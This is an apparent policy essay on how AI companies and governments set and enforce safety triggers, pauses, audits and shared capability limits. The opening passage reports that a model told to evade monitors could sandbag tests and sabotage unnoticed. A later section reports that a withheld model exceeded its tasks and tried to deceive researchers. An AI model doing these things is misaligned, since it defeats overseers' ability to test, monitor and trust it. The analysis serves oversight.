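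When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for the behavior. It found no sign that the model was hiding secret messages in ordinary text. But under OpenAI's framework, if testers discover that a Critical model can undermine safeguards, the case for releasing it has to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI says it relies mainly on Astra's good behavior and uses monitoring as a second layer. These layers are not fully independent, because good behavior is harder to verify when the model can hide its reasoning.

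OpenAI did at least disclose this finding in a short summary on launch day. A company that wanted only to reassure its customers could have left it deep in a long technical document.

OpenAI introduced an internal trigger that is smaller in scope than its framework but much stricter. When its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue. This rule is practical because most stops would be short and would affect a single piece of work. The framework's halt could delay the company's work by months, which may be why OpenAI has never made it automatic.

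OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

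### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI had reasons to revise its framework other than evading it. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when Critical abilities were hypothetical, and it focuses on what must happen before a release. The July incident happened during testing and involved models with their normal safeguards switched off, one of which was not yet on sale. OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach that would also cover training, and that it would involve outside organisations.

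Bogen's worry from 2025 still applies, since OpenAI announced the revision just as a model was reaching the threshold. A revision can fix the gaps found in July while also removing a promise that became inconvenient in August. Readers of the new version could check whether it still contains a halt, whether the halt begins when a test cannot rule out the danger, and whether OpenAI states in advance what its safeguards have to achieve. A version that drops the halt but requires strong protection from the start of training might still make the company safer, though outsiders would have less to hold it to.

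### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

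Unlike the slowdown in August, this decision kept a finished product from customers. Headlines again used different verbs for it, including "cancelled", "shelved" and, in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the milder "holds off". It was a decision about release, and the reports do not describe a halt to development.

OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, whereas the thresholds in its framework concern what a model can do. It could have reached the same decision under the framework, since a Critical model that ignores its limits may not satisfy the requirement to minimise risk. But in the phrase it gave the press, OpenAI referred only to a "bar", without saying where the bar was or how far the model fell below it. Like Anthropic when it delayed a model in November, OpenAI applied a standard that outsiders had not seen.

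Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt, but several did not want to rely on the company's word alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release, and said that independent overseers should examine such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, and thought that talk of slowing down had produced little change and that governments should set enforceable limits.

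Baronchelli's comparison is partly fair, but a carmaker has to meet safety standards it did not write. OpenAI also gave up less than a carmaker with only one model would have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers still had new products to buy. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back an upgrade when tests find misbehavior. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it had nothing else to sell, or if a competitor had just overtaken it.

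Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. Whether the problem remains is the main question about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, about seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. In the meantime, METR had reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored AI agents inside the company. Seven weeks allows time for more training and testing, but the delay does not show that OpenAI fixed the problem. To check, outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests, including some that OpenAI had not used in training, and the level that OpenAI required the models to reach.

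## Laws, outside evaluators and shared limits as ways to make triggers binding

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work in 2026, each company decided for itself when it would be safe to resume. Outsiders could make some of these decisions instead. Governments can punish a company that breaks a commitment, evaluators can reveal the breach, and competitors can make the same commitment so that keeping it puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. But so far, companies write most of the triggers themselves.

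### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models and judges its safeguards. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must follow its framework and may not mislead the public about it. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

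SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard that all developers share. A company therefore has to halt only if it promised to, and if it promised only to hold a meeting, holding the meeting is enough. Each extra promise gives a company another way to break the law, so it has a reason to promise less. That may be why Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework for legal purposes.

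A developer can also change its framework without permission or a waiting period. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. It could weaken a threshold, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old one, and justify the change four weeks later.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company covered by the main duties takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could hurt it more than the fine, but no ruling on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had been reported by July 2026.

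New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by barring a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its rules for changing a framework resemble California's.

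Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, adds annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among state laws. An auditor might catch a company that had quietly interpreted its trigger too narrowly. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a response. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, leave a safety margin, and not proceed with a model that exceeds the limit. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the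 code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The company still chooses the limit, and it can change its framework if it sends the EU's AI Office the new version and a record of what changed and why within five business days. But the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue, which is much harder to ignore than 18 hours' worth, though there is little record so far of how the Commission uses this new power.

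One good reason to let companies revise their thresholds is that tests can become outdated. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to expect to update their own legal thresholds and sometimes to replace the underlying measure. A test written into law in 2025 might well have been one that every new model now passes. But legislators could have let companies tighten a threshold immediately and made them wait before loosening one.

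### Bills that would let the government stop a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Release would no longer be the default, so a company that kept arguing about whether its model was dangerous would only delay its own product. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18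 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block its model.

Amodei also wants new legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of frontier development as a whole. Johnson reports that he considers two ways to control that overall pace. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could forbid them to train and release new models until they have matching safeguards. He is more "enthusiastic" about the second method, mandatory pauses, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause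 is warranted.

The reward is an advantage, but this kind of pause needs a trigger, and somebody has to judge whether the safeguards match the danger. A limit on research computing requires no such judgment, so a company could not escape it by reinterpreting a test. But the limit would burden companies just as much when their models were safe, and it would restrain them less as researchers learned to get more out of each chip.

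The proposed speed limit is closer to an automatic rule. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out on itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

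A law that applied to every American developer would partly answer the objection about competition. In the earlier example, a pause became worthwhile when rivals restored half of the averted harm instead of 80%, and a domestic law could have a similar effect if the closest rivals are American. Chinese companies could still continue. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow Chinese developers in other ways. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group had earlier described a plan that put an international agreement first.

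Critics also doubt that regulators have the expertise to tell a dangerous model from a false alarm. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives them some support. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the government used an export control directive to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials said that someone had jailbroken Fable. Critics replied that the jailbreak was little more than a request to fix some code, and older models could find the same weaknesses. Whoever was right, the government acted within days, much faster than the authorities in most of the cases described earlier. But there was no published threshold from which Anthropic could have learned what to avoid.

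False alarms would be more disruptive under a law that required a pause after every positive result, since about five in six positive results were false in the earlier example. The law could limit this disruption by making the first pause short and using it for a second, independent test. Passing laws slowly is also dangerous. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that SB 53, which it considers fairly light-touch, passed nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, when Amodei thought powerful AI was only one or two years away.

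Amodei wants ordinary liability to continue alongside any new rules, so that complying with them would not be a sufficient defense. After an accident, a company that had explained away its own trigger might have to justify that in court. This would make reinterpreting a trigger riskier, but it could also discourage companies from writing down clear triggers that a lawyer could later use against them.

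### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Six people from METR have since moved into its offices, where they use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training and question the people making decisions about it. They could therefore notice a problem at the belief or classification stage, which outsiders normally cannot see.

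METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require it to black out certain sensitive findings. Some redactions are reasonable, because the details of a biological test might help an attacker. It matters a great deal whether METR may tell readers that the redactions affected its conclusions.

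Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But it is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also has an interest in Claude's success because it helps other companies use the model.

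Anthropic has not said that any of these evaluators can stop a release. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) attacks the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and even they struggled to restrain banks that they had put on a watch list long before the banks failed.

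An evaluator without a veto can still affect a company's decision. Suppose that a company that reinterprets a trigger loses 1 if nobody outside finds out and 11 if an evaluator exposes it. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2, slightly more than the 1.9 lost by pausing in the earlier example, so the company should pause. This works only if exposure hurts the company, which depends on customers, staff, investors or officials caring about what the evaluator reports. A company could also end the arrangement before a difficult decision, though outsiders would probably take that as a warning.

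### A common threshold

Evaluators can do more if every company's threshold means the same thing. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them, which companies could exceed but not undercut. For hacking and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, calculated as in the earlier example of 10,000 attacks a year. For each route *j* by which someone might attack, it is

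E[H*ⱼ*] = N*ⱼ* × P*ⱼ* × h*ⱼ*

for N attempts with a chance of success P and harm h per success. They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences across all the routes. They then multiply the total by a number that reflects who can use the model. It is 1 for a model open to the public, less for one restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download. If public access to a model would add $100 million of harm a year, and vetting cut exposure to 2% of the public level, the model would add $2 million.

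The researchers estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The researchers treat these figures as illustrations because they chose many of the inputs themselves and assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. They are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

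Their proposed trigger for hacking uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network instead of relying on these estimates. No model from before 2026 had completed it, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Each model would get a fixed number of attempts and a fixed amount of computing, and would need stronger safeguards if its success rate was distinguishable from zero. Under this rule, both models would have triggered the same duty to strengthen safeguards in April 2026, even though Anthropic had no hacking threshold of its own.

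One lucky attempt can set off the trigger, even though the rule's statistical test is meant to prevent this. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts it there. The chance of setting off the trigger therefore rises quickly with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting it off in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

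The method produces no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have no data on how often each stage succeeds, and no single existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and able to cover a whole attack. AI has helped most with planning, while handling and spreading a dangerous organism still require physical work and practical skill. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of planning an attack well and a 1% chance of carrying out the rest. If AI raises the chance of planning well to 90%, the overall chance rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, but nobody can check the 1% figure.

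In Anthropic's own trials with experts, participants with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. With samples this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that the leading companies have already implicitly accepted. They settle on progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, which yields 12 months of extra progress, as much as doubling the rate for a year. A shared minimum like this can be much looser than the strictest company's rule. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met after METR had estimated that progress was at about twice the normal rate. The minimum would therefore restrain careless companies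 more than careful ones, and only if somebody enforced it. Anterola and colleagues say that their hacking threshold can be verified now but that no institution yet has the power to enforce it.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. Before each increase, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

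OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick the week before. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, identifies it as perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words, so a better model has a lower perplexity. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

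Perplexity has some of the qualities that a good trigger needs. It is a single number, and researchers can forecast it before they train a large model, so a company could know in advance that a training run would cross a limit set on it. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models, even though they help competitors see how advanced the models are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. It quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

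Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

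Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit that covered only pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

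He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the results conflict. If any one measure is enough to stop a model, false alarms become more common, as they do when a company runs more tests. If stopping a model requires all of them, a company can avoid it by gaming the easiest one.

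### Redrafting a vague trigger

Suppose a company's framework contains this promise: "If a model shows significant hacking ability, we will apply appropriate safeguards before wide release." The company can decide later what counts as "significant", "appropriate" and "wide". The table shows a stricter version and the most obvious way each part of it could fail. The stricter version takes its simulated attack from Anterola and colleagues.

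| Part | Redrafted version | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The model completes the 32-step attack at least once in 20 attempts, with a fixed computing budget | The model deliberately underperforms, or the budget is too small to reveal its ability |
| Measurer | An outside evaluator, paid from a fund that all developers support | The evaluator has too few staff or depends on the company for access |
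| Deadline | The evaluator reports within 10 days of the end of training, before staff use the model for anything but testing | The model causes harm during training or testing |
| Default response | No release, wider internal use or further training until the evaluator confirms that safeguards named in advance work | The company continues the work under another model's name |
| Waiver rule | Three people with no stake in the release may allow a 30-day exception, in writing | The panel renews the exception again and again |
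| Publication duty | The company publishes results and waivers within 7 days, and gives 90 days' notice before weakening the rule | The company abandons the whole policy |

The waiver panel could also consider what competitors are doing. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests letting a company exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. In the redraft, the company would have to show this to people who gain nothing from agreeing.

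Even if everyone followed this version honestly, it would miss some dangerous models. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts. With 60 attempts, that falls to about 5%, but the test takes three times as much computing.

The indicator is also out of date. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026, so more capable models would almost certainly set off the trigger every time. That might be acceptable for a rule that requires basic safeguards, but the indicator could not identify a model that needed much stronger ones. The company would have a good reason to ask for a harder test, and outsiders would again have to decide whether it was trying to fix the rule or avoid it.

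The company also needs a reason to obey. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies file their if-then plans, backed by bonds they forfeit if they don't act when a trigger is met. These bonds resemble the deposits in the smoking trials. With the earlier numbers, a bond worth 3 would be enough when pausing costs 1.9, but not after the company has grown and pausing costs 6.9. The bond would therefore have to grow with the company's revenue.

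A company could instead put the redrafted trigger in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Failing to follow the trigger would then violate state law, though the $1 million fine might be smaller than the cost of a pause. If the company weakened the trigger without the 90 days' notice its framework required, California could argue that it had violated the framework, and the company could reply that the new version no longer required notice.
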